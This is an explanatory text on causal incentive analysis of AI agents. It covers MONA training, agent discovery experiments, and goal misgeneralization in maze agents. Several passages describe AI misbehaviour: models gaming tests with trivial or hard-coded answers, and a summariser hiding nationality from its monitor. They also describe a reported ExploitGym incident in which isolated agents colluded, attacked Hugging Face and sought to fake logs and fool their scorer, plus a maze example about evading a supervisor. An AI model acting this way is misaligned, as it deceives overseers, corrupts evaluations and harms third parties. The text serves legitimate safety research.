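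According to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), Denison and colleagues provided early evidence in 2024 by showing that language models could progress from telling users what they wanted to hear to subtler forms of reward tampering. Chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user feedback in 2024 also learned to influence their ratings.

Most reward hacking that researchers have seen since then involves unintended solutions, such as code with hard-coded test answers. Turner has argued that these cases don't refute him, and he is right that they don't meet his definition. A model that passes a test this way may be pursuing the reward, or it may have learned that people ask for such code. To tell which, we would have to make it choose between solving the task and getting a high score.

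An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) comes close to such a test. The researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summaries alone. A second model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, although knowing it would have helped with the decisions. The trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that mentioning nationality increased the reward, but the model still hid it. An agent that pursued reward would have mentioned nationality openly, which would have raised its reward and made the decision easier.

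Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training, so it rarely tried the higher-reward behaviour. That fits the formula above, in which training cannot strengthen an action that the agent never takes. This was a single accidental experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, so it is weak evidence about systems that can reason at length about how someone will score them.

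### Training that looks one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), a training method that prevents multi-step reward hacks, such as taking an early action to make a later reward easier to get. It doesn't require anyone to detect the hack.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action to maximise its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA trains an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ to maximise only

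$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans that the overseer can see the point of. In practice, the researchers split each recorded run into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and then apply the usual policy gradient update.

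Farquhar and colleagues use influence diagrams to show which incentive MONA removes. In ordinary training, directed paths lead from an action through every later state to every later reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on all of them. With MONA, later rewards are no longer utilities for the present action, so the incentive remains only on the state that the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent may still try to mislead its overseer, but it has no reason to prepare a hack that would earn reward later. Farquhar and colleagues note that the redesigned recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA that doesn't use the real reward.

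In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to solve it. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but didn't check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

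Suppose the model could write either thorough tests, 60% of which its code would pass, or trivial tests that any code would pass. Both sets earn 0.1 for correctness. The total reward is 0.7 with thorough tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA counts only the 0.1, so it favours neither set.

Ordinary training went as this calculation predicts. After about 500 training steps, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. Later its code returned a constant. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate high-quality tests, and this held over ten runs of each method. The comparison is somewhat artificial because the researchers told the model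 it was a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

In the loan experiment, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, and in 70% of cases it also matched whether their income exceeded their expenses. A model scored +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so without using nationality it could average at most 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored above this, and the MONA model ended close to it. The monitor's penalties were below 0.002 out of 1 for both models, so it did not detect the difference. Changing only the applicant's nationality sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance but barely changed the MONA model's.

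The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both. Heath analysed data that Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural network trained with PPO. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and to the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

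MONA also removed the hack from a policy that always blocked the camera at the start of training, so it does more than keep the agent from discovering hacks. Hacking became more common when the agent could look further ahead. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but it could still do so without hacking.

### When the approval is imperfect

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with loan applications. They had a frozen copy of a model decide on each summary and used the result as the approval. The summariser learned to influence the frozen model through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer who approves actions because they led to good results is in effect using ordinary reinforcement learning.

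Real overseers will often be models trained on examples. Heath tried such overseers in Camera Dropbox and saw no hacking in the best run, but the agent did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. These runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agent had learned too little for the absence of hacking to be reassuring.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. MONA can also reduce performance, since an overseer won't approve a good plan that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's famous move 37, which looked like a mistake to the best human Go players. They also show that even a perfectly trained MONA agent could find a hack by accident,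 if its first step happened to look good for other reasons.

Turner's objection matters less for MONA than for the diagrams of reward tampering, because MONA changes what training reinforces and works whether or not the policy pursues reward. But removing the incentive from training does not remove goals that a model acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Ngo's argument that a model trained myopically may still learn to plan within a task.

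They considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, since developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it. By August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

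### Agents that studied their scorer

The largest of these incidents took place at OpenAI in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a string called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw couldn't be used in the intended way. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, mostly after receiving impossible tasks. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

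Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the flags without using the flaws. Based on the published description of ExploitGym, however, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained any other way. They spent the following days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, alter their logs or interfere with the scoring. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

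METR's evidence is extensive but incomplete. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. But they spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

We can interpret the agents' aim in terms of value of information. In the diagram, the agent's actions and the scorer's rule both affect the score, and the agent can't observe the rule. Suppose the scorer checks transcripts in one of two equally likely ways, and any given disguise gets past only one of them. An agent with an impossible task and a flag it shouldn't have scores 0.5 on average if it guesses which check the scorer uses and 1 if it knows, so learning the rule is worth 0.5. Learning the rule is worth nothing to an agent that can complete the task honestly, because it scores 1 either way. This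 would explain why most of the agents that looked for cheats had impossible tasks.

By contrast, the answers had no value to agents that already had the flags, just as race had no value to a grade predictor that had the school as an input.

Choosing the right variables is easy after reading METR's report. But the attack surprised one of the investigators, who had followed such risks closely enough for METR to send her to OpenAI, as she writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. We should therefore ask what a diagram drawn before the test would have shown.

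A causal incentive analysis would have shown that the agents might value knowing the scorer's rule, since the rule directly affects the score. But by the same criterion, they might also have valued knowing the answers, the details of the target software and anything else that affects success. To rank the scorer above these, an analyst would have had to foresee that the agents would obtain the flags quickly and that many tasks were impossible.

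The analyst would also have needed to know what the agents believed. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags. A model built from the real scorer would have predicted that they would do this. The scorer's rule is fixed in that model, so learning it has no value, and the model would not have predicted the search for information that led to the attack.

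The designers had also intended to keep the agents apart, so their diagram would probably have contained a single agent with no route to Hugging Face. Even with the agents connected, a model in which each one maximises its own score misses part of what happened. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. Some of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag, so they had less to lose, but maximising their own scores gave them no reason to help.

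The incident does not settle the dispute with Turner either. The agents kept trying to pass after finding that they could not do the task as intended, which suggests they were pursuing the score. But because the task was impossible, they never had to choose between completing it and getting the score. ExploitGym is also a benchmark, and METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, so we don't know what behaviour training had reinforced.

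METR's report, as posted on LessWrong, describes one agent that read about the attack, judged it malicious and refused to take part, while 700 others joined in. Its score depended on the scorer in the same way as theirs, so a diagram of the test would have given the same prediction for all of them.

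## A mouse on ice and the search for the right diagram

In every case so far, an analyst drew the diagram from what they knew about the system, and the prediction depended on that diagram being right. The people who set up the ExploitGym test, for example, would probably have drawn the wrong one. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, propose checking the diagram by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. We can therefore look for agents by changing the effects of actions and seeing which systems adapt.

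*Discovering Agents* uses the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and otherwise ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and if it chooses left, 30% of the time.

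Let p be the probability that the mouse ends up where it chose, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. Going right then succeeds with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

so it is the better choice when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If someone moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, a mouse that knows this goes left. It also goes left if the ice starts to reverse three moves out of four. If both things happen, it goes right again.

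A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent by this definition. Orseau and colleagues had earlier proposed that a system is an agent if an objective gives a short description of its behaviour. That definition depends only on what the system actually does, so the rock could wrongly count as an agent.

### Mechanism nodes

The diagram has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. A *mechanised causal graph* gives each variable a second node for its mechanism, as we saw with Mr Jones's sprinkler. The mechanism is the mouse's policy for the choice, the iciness p for the position, and the distribution q for getting the cheese. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced graphs of this kind for games, because the usual models leave out how the players arrive at their policies.

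Arrows can also run from one mechanism to another, as they do here from the iciness and the cheese distribution to the policy. Causal models usually assume there are no such arrows. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example that turning on a hose wets the ground but doesn't affect how rain wets it. An adapting agent breaks this assumption. The arrows may also form loops, because two players' policies can depend on each other.

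A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change to a mechanism, which makes it a pre-policy intervention. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. Changing the ice in every round is a mechanism intervention. To see its effect on the policy, we let the mouse finish learning and then watch many more rounds (strictly, infinitely many). Moving the cheese in just one of those later rounds is a post-policy intervention.

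The repeated game also explains where arrows between mechanisms come from. The cheese distribution affects whether the mouse finds cheese in one round, which affects its policy in the next. If we leave the earlier rounds out of the graph, we replace them with a direct arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy. Ånestrand's *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (2024) develops this into a general method for turning a model of the learning process into a model of the system after learning has converged. He notes that the resulting model describes goal-directed behaviour only under certain conditions.

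### From experiments to a diagram

The first algorithm in *Discovering Agents* takes the results of interventions on every variable and every mechanism, and builds the mechanised graph in three steps:

1. For each ordered pair of nodes, hold all the other nodes fixed, change the first node, and draw an arrow if the second one responds. The mouse's graph has six nodes and so 30 pairs. The position responds to the choice, the cheese outcome responds to the position, each variable responds to its own mechanism, and the policy responds to the iciness and to the cheese distribution.
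2. Check that each variable has exactly one mechanism and that no arrow runs from a variable to a mechanism. If this fails, stop and report an error.
3. Decide which arrows between mechanisms are *terminal*. An arrow from W's mechanism to V's is terminal if V's mechanism still responds when W has lost its effect on everything downstream, but stops responding when V has lost its own effects.

Terminal arrows show what an agent cares about for its own sake. The first test for them removes a variable's downstream effects. For the mouse's position, the experimenter does this by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. If the mouse knows this, it has no reason to adapt to the ice, so the arrow from the iciness to the policy is not terminal. Getting the cheese has no downstream effects to remove, so the policy still responds to the cheese distribution. In the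 second test, the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese distribution. The arrow from the cheese distribution to the policy is terminal because the response persists in the first test and disappears in the second.

The second algorithm turns this graph into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. For the mouse, the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the position is a chance variable, as in the original diagram. A third algorithm does the reverse, using a version of d-separation to work out which mechanisms an agent's best policy could depend on.

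Terminal arrows distinguish what an agent wants from what it uses as a means. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses structural causal influence models to define an agent's intention in terms of its reasons for making a decision.

### When the experiments mislead

The paper proves that the two algorithms recover the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that the agent knows about every mechanism intervention and responds with its best policy. If a mouse goes right out of habit, its policy doesn't respond to any intervention, so the algorithms find no agent. Another is that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the same one. When the experimenter places the mouse at random, all its policies are equally good. If it still changed its choice whenever the cheese moved, the algorithm would wrongly label the arrow non-terminal.

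The experimenter must also be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. If they could vary p only between 0.6 and 0.9, the mouse's best choice would never depend on p, and the arrow from the iciness would be missing. A fourth assumption is that only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.

The paper describes the remaining assumption as the most restrictive. Each agent must have its own utility and be able to affect it through its decision. A person and a robot that want the same thing, as in the off-switch game, don't have separate utilities, so the algorithm treats all their decisions as those of a single agent.

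The second part can fail for ticket inspections on a railway. The company decides each day whether to inspect, and passengers decide whether to buy a ticket before they know if an inspector is coming. If we ignore the income from fines, an inspection doesn't affect the company's revenue that day, but a policy of inspecting regularly does, because it changes how often passengers buy tickets. The algorithm holds the passengers' policy fixed when it tests the company's, so it finds no response and labels the inspections as chance. An analyst who relied on it would miss an agent that influences others only through what they expect it to do.

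The result also depends on which variables the analyst includes. In another of the paper's examples, an engineer's blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. With all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correct reading is its utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the reading makes the thermometer the utility. *Discovering Agents* accepts this and treats the choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) similarly lets the observer set the boundary between agent and environment.

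Carey, commenting on the paper's forum post, argued that the paper doesn't provide a full procedure for identifying agents. To apply its method to a physical system, we would first need to know what counts as a policy and what counts as a representation of its effects. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that the repeated game gives a natural way to separate variables from mechanisms. That works for the mouse, and for software that we can run thousands of times, but it doesn't help much with a system that faces a situation only once.

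Running time is a smaller problem. Kenton estimated in the same discussion that it would grow with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. But for each pair the algorithm may have to try every combination of settings for the other nodes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Everitt considers practical algorithms almost irrelevant because he sees the work's main value as clarifying concepts. The paper works out its examples by reasoning about the experiments, without running them on trained systems.

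### The actor and the critic

One of these examples shows how a plausible diagram can give the wrong answer. Suppose an actor-critic system controls the mouse. The actor chooses the direction, and the critic states the chance of finding cheese on the left and on the right. If R is 1 when the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, and Y is the critic's prediction for the direction the actor chose, the critic's utility is

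$$W = -(R - Y)^2$$

The actor's utility is Y, so it picks the direction with the higher prediction. With the original ice and cheese, the critic predicts 0.3 for left and 0.7 for right, so the actor goes right.

An analyst might treat the actor as a component that follows advice and draw the critic as the only agent. The critic's predictions then affect its utility only through Y. The mouse's position and the cheese also affect the utility, but no directed path leads to them from the critic's decision. (The actor's policy depends on the critic's, but the diagram omits this link because it is between mechanisms.) By the graphical criterion, the system therefore has no instrumental control incentive on where the mouse goes or whether it gets the cheese, yet it is clearly trying to influence both. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem with the group in 2019 as a reason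 to doubt incentive analysis.

If the ice starts to reverse most moves, the critic changes its predictions to 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right, and the actor goes left. If we hold the predictions at their old values and repeat the change to the ice, the actor still goes right. So the iciness affects the actor's policy only through the critic's, and the correct diagram has no direct arrow from the iciness to the actor. The actor's policy responds to how Y is calculated, so the algorithm labels the actor's choice as a decision with Y as its utility. It labels the predictions as a separate agent's decision, with W as the utility.

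The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent criterion no longer applies. The authors say a multi-agent version would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, but they leave this to future work.

We can also leave out the critic, its prediction and its utility, which gives the mouse's original diagram, where a single agent has an instrumental control incentive on its position. Both the detailed and the simplified diagram are accurate. The analyst's diagram is wrong because it includes the actor's choice but treats the actor's policy as if it never adapted. Kenton expects that simplifying a model this way can change the number of agents in it but usually not whether it has any, though he had no results on this.

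### The same diagram with different mechanisms

A diagram can also mislead when every arrow in it is right. The diagram of the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks shows no incentive to change opinions, but we saw that the redesign fails if the designers train the click model on ordinary logs. *Discovering Agents* points out that the influence diagram is the same however they train the click model.

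Suppose the chance that a polarising post makes a user extreme rises from 0.2 to 0.6. In our earlier example, this raises the post's clicks from 0.42 to 0.66, compared with 0.5 for the calm post. A click model trained on new logs will learn this, so the recommender will switch to the polarising post. In the mechanised graph, a path now leads from the mechanism of users' opinions, through the mechanism of predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy. The recommender is adapting to how its posts change people, so its influence on them is goal-directed. There is no such path if the designers obtain the click model as Everitt and colleagues intended.

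The paper concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy has an incoming arrow. Several people behind the earlier results helped write the paper, which describes this as often a reasonable assumption. It is less reasonable for systems with many learned parts. A reward model trained on human ratings, for example, depends on how people respond to the system's outputs, and may change each time the developers retrain it.

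### Frozen policies

The paper's definition of an agent usually excludes systems that have finished learning. Suppose someone changes a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. A designer who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat. By the paper's definition, the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, but the thermostat alone isn't. Similarly, the training process of a reinforcement learning system is an agent, but the policy it produces usually isn't, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt to changes in the effects of its actions.

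This may seem strange if the frozen policy is good at its task, but it places the goal-directedness where the adaptation happens. Everitt said in the forum discussion that a reflex similarly inherits its agency from evolution. He was interested in "proper agents", which can adapt by themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A species may evolve warmer fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts by making mechanism interventions that last for different lengths of time.

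### What would it do with a new action?

For a trained system, this question can mean three things: what it would do after retraining, what it would do if someone told it about the action in its input, or what it would do with neither retraining nor notice. Suppose the mouse learned to go right on the original ice, and then a path on which it never slips opens along the wall. If it takes this path to the right-hand square, it gets the cheese 90% of the time. The table gives the results for this change and for the case where the ice starts to reverse most moves.

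| | Ice reverses most moves | Path along the wall opens |
|---|---|---|
| After retraining | Goes left, 70% | Takes the path to the right, 90% |
| Told in its input, policy frozen | 70% if it can use the message, 30% if not | 90% if it can use the message, 70% if not |
| No notice, policy frozen | Goes right, 30% | Goes right across the ice, 70% |

Incentive analysis addresses the question about retraining by comparing the best policy without the new option to the best policy with it. This assumes that something, perhaps the training process or an agent that plans, can choose the policy again with the option available. The result of retraining also depends on the learning algorithm, since some algorithms would leave the delivery robot on the direct route however long they trained it.

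If the agent's policy is frozen and the agent isn't told about the change, we don't need to consider incentives. The agent will keep doing what it did before, and we can find the outcome by running its policy in the changed environment. The outcome can still be bad, as when the mouse on the reversed ice gets the cheese only 30% of the time.

Telling the agent about the ice is the most complicated case. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* shows that any intervention breaks down into four basic kinds, one of which is adding a new variable. The message is such a variable, with an arrow into the mouse's decision. An agent that can choose its policy again will take the message into account, but an agent with a frozen policy can do so only if the policy already contains a suitable response.

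How the mouse responds to a message depends on its training. Suppose the ice reverses most moves in half of the training rounds, and a message before each round says which kind of ice it is. A mouse that uses the messages gets the cheese 70% of the time, and one that ignores them gets it 50% of the time. The messages have a value of information of 0.2, so training favors a policy that uses them. After the policy is frozen, the mouse will still respond correctly to a message about the ice. But if every message in training was about the ice and a new one says that a path has opened along the wall, we can't use incentive analysis to predict how the mouse will respond.

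*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) tested transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, in a similar situation. Algorithm Distillation, a method for training transformers to learn new tasks from their context, struggled when the available actions were new. The researchers changed the method to represent each action by a random code that was different at every training step, so the model had to infer from the context what each action did. Trained this way, the model could adapt to new actions. This early result is only weak evidence of how well current language models use a tool they have never seen.

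Language models make the distinction between frozen and retrained policies less clear. MacDermott and colleagues place them at the highest of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's four levels of adaptation, because they learn from humans during training and can learn some things from the prompt. A developer who gives a frozen model a new tool usually describes it in the prompt. If the model then uses the tool as a retrained model would, incentive analysis predicts its behaviour even though its weights haven't changed. The model together with its prompt then also meets the definition of an agent, at least for changes the prompt can describe.

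A model may also find a new option without being told. Nobody told the agents in the ExploitGym test that they could communicate, but they discovered a way to do it during the test. We therefore can't assume that a capable model will behave as before just because nobody told it about a change.

*CausaLab* (2026) tests whether a model can learn how something works within a single episode. The agent starts with measurements of crystals, including a frequency that depends on their other properties. It can change one property of a test crystal at a time and see the new frequency. It must then predict the frequency of a second crystal that it can't experiment on, and state which properties affect the frequency and by how much. An agent would need this ability to adapt to a new action it discovered, but the test doesn't show whether the agent would use what it learned to pursue a goal of its own.

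## A maze agent whose goal is uncertain

Experiments on the icy floor can show that the mouse is seeking the cheese, because the experimenter can change any mechanism and watch how the mouse adapts. An analyst usually has only a trained agent and a record of its behavior in training, which several goals would explain equally well. A candidate goal is an objective that fits all of the agent's observed behavior.

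### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an agent trained in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent picks up any key it comes across. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. It earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that went after every key did well. The researchers then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent still found its way around, but it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. The extra keys earned it nothing, and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for a goal other than the one its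 designers trained it on.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task on a smaller grid. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and reversed mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of reversed mazes in training and tested the agents only on reversed ones. With standard training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were reversed.

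Other tasks needed less variation in training. Langosco and colleagues also used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent must reach a coin. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent learned to run to the right and often ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a small share of mazes that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the agent's average reward is within 0.05 of the best possible. If only 4% of mazes distinguish the goals, an agent with the wrong goal can get no reward in those mazes and still be within 0.05 of the best average.

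### One diagram for each goal

When we don't know the agent's goal, we can list the possible goals, draw a diagram for each, and compare what the diagrams imply for the option we plan to add.

An agent is in a maze with two keys and four chests. The designers rewarded goal A, which gives 1 point per chest opened. Goal B gives 1 point per chest opened and 1 per key. We can't assume that the agent has goal A, because researchers disagree about whether trained agents pursue their reward. Fetching a key subtracts 0.1 points, and opening a chest subtracts nothing.

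In both diagrams, the decision affects which keys the agent holds, the keys affect how many chests it opens, and the chests affect its utility. An arrow also runs directly from the decision to the utility to represent the penalty for fetching keys. The diagram for goal B has one more arrow, from the keys to the utility. Each key raises the utility by 0.9 under goal A and by 1.9 under goal B, so both agents fetch both keys and open two chests.

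We add a lever that opens every chest without keys and carries no penalty for pulling it. Both diagrams gain an arrow from the decision to the chests, and both agents pull the lever. Under goal A, keys are now worthless, so the agent avoids the 0.1 penalty for fetching one. Under goal B, each key is still worth 0.9 after that penalty, so the agent fetches both keys.

The table gives the best plan and its utility for this and some other changes. In the last two rows there is no lever, and half the time a supervisor stops the agent after its first key and chest. The agent can avoid the supervisor by taking a detour.

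| Situation | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Two keys, four chests | Fetches both keys, 1.8 | Fetches both keys, 3.8 |
| Lever added | Pulls it, fetches no keys, 4 | Pulls it, fetches both keys, 5.8 |
| Four keys, two chests | Fetches two keys, 1.8 | Fetches four keys, 5.6 |
| Supervisor, detour costs 0.2 | Takes the detour, 1.6 | Takes the detour, 3.6 |
| Supervisor, detour costs 0.6 | Risks being stopped, 1.35 | Takes the detour, 3.2 |

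We need the numbers here because the graphs alone don't distinguish the two goals. With the lever in place, both diagrams still have a directed path from the decision through the keys to the utility, so both admit an instrumental control incentive on the keys. If we instead removed the locks from the chests, the arrow from keys to chests would disappear, and the diagram for goal A would no longer admit this incentive, while the diagram for goal B still would. Only an agent with goal B would then have any value of control over the number of keys.

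All of this assumes that the agent knows what the lever does and can choose its policy again.

### Predictions that hold for every candidate

Sometimes we don't need to know which goal is right. Both agents pull the lever, and both avoid the supervisor when the penalty for the detour is 0.2, so designers worried about the detour could act on that prediction without investigating the agent's goal further.

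Whether the two candidate goals lead to the same prediction depends on the penalty for taking the detour. An agent with goal A takes the detour if the penalty is below 0.45, and an agent with goal B takes it if the penalty is below 0.95. The predictions differ between those values, and above 0.95 neither agent takes the detour. So if designers can raise the penalty above 0.95, they can predict that the agent will not take the detour, whichever of the two goals it has.

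We could instead combine the candidates into one goal, which gives a definite prediction but can hide a disagreement between them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) develops a method of this kind, which picks a central reward function from those that fit an expert's behaviour and uses it to predict what the expert would do elsewhere. In our example, the average of goals A and B gives a reward of 1 per chest and 0.5 per key. An agent with that goal would fetch both keys after pulling the lever, for a gain of 0.4 each, but the prediction would not show that one of our two candidates implies the opposite.

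### Options that separate the candidates

Where the candidate goals imply different behavior, we can add an option to find out which is right. The lever is a good choice because it is harmless and because what the agent does with the keys afterwards depends on its goal.

This method also works with more than two candidate goals. Suppose each chest is worth 1 to the agent and each key is worth k. In the original maze, the agent fetches both keys whenever k is above −0.9, so even an agent that mildly dislikes keys would behave as we have seen. With the lever in place, it fetches a key only if k is above 0.1. If it does fetch one, we can narrow the range for k further by moving the keys further away, so that reaching one lowers the agent's score by 0.5, and seeing whether it still goes.

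Langosco and colleagues describe how to update on such tests when the agent's behaviour is noisy. We assign each candidate goal a prior probability, multiply it by the probability that an agent with that goal would have behaved as observed, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose we start at 50% for each goal, and an agent follows the best plan for its goal 90% of the time. Watching it in the original maze leaves both goals at 50%, because the best plan there is the same for both. If it then pulls the lever and fetches the keys, goal B rises to 90%. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments.

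Some tests reveal a wrong goal more clearly than others, and we can measure this by *regret*, the best possible score minus the agent's score. In the maze with the lever, an agent with goal B scores 3.8 out of a possible 4 by the designers' standard, so its regret is 0.2. In a maze with ten keys, three chests and no lever, it fetches all ten keys and scores 2 out of a possible 2.7, so its regret is 0.7.

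Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret to correct the goal during training. A second program, the adversary, searches for mazes where the agent's current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on those. The researchers prove that an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case regret will be close to optimal in any mix of mazes, so it can't have learned a goal that fails badly in some mazes.

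In their experiments, the result depended on how well the adversary could estimate regret. When a program calculated the best possible score exactly, the most flexible adversary prevented the problem even if only one training maze in 100,000 was reversed. Without that program, the adversary had to use the highest score the agent had ever reached in a maze. It then did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests task, because an agent rarely reaches a high score by chance when chests are scarce. Regret-based training also requires a reliable reward for the intended goal in the unusual mazes. Designers who have such a reward can remove the problem through training, but an analyst who receives a finished agent can only test it.

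### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

The lever makes it possible to tell goals A and B apart because it changes what the agent's actions can do. Without such a change, watching the agent for longer would not help, which is a general problem with inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward function that explains observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, begin by characterising all the reward functions that do so. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for a reward that depends only on the state. A policy π that always takes action a₁ is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every other action a,

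$$\sum_{s'} P_{a_1}(s' \mid s)\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P_{a}(s' \mid s)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $P_a(s' \mid s)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the total reward the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards. If the reward is zero everywhere, both sides are zero and the condition always holds, so every policy is optimal. Every policy is also optimal if every state gives the same reward. These rewards are called degenerate, and no behaviour can rule them out.

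Ng and Russell choose among the rewards that fit by preferring simple ones. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they use a penalty that encourages the reward to be non-zero in only a few states. A similar rule would choose goal A in our maze, because goal A rewards one kind of thing and goal B rewards two. But the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained behaved more like one with goal B.

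Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. The best known is *potential shaping*. We choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states in which the episode has ended, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

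$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Each step adds an amount that the next step subtracts, so over a whole episode the total reward changes only by −Φ of the starting state. The agent's actions don't affect this change, so the best policy stays the same in every environment.

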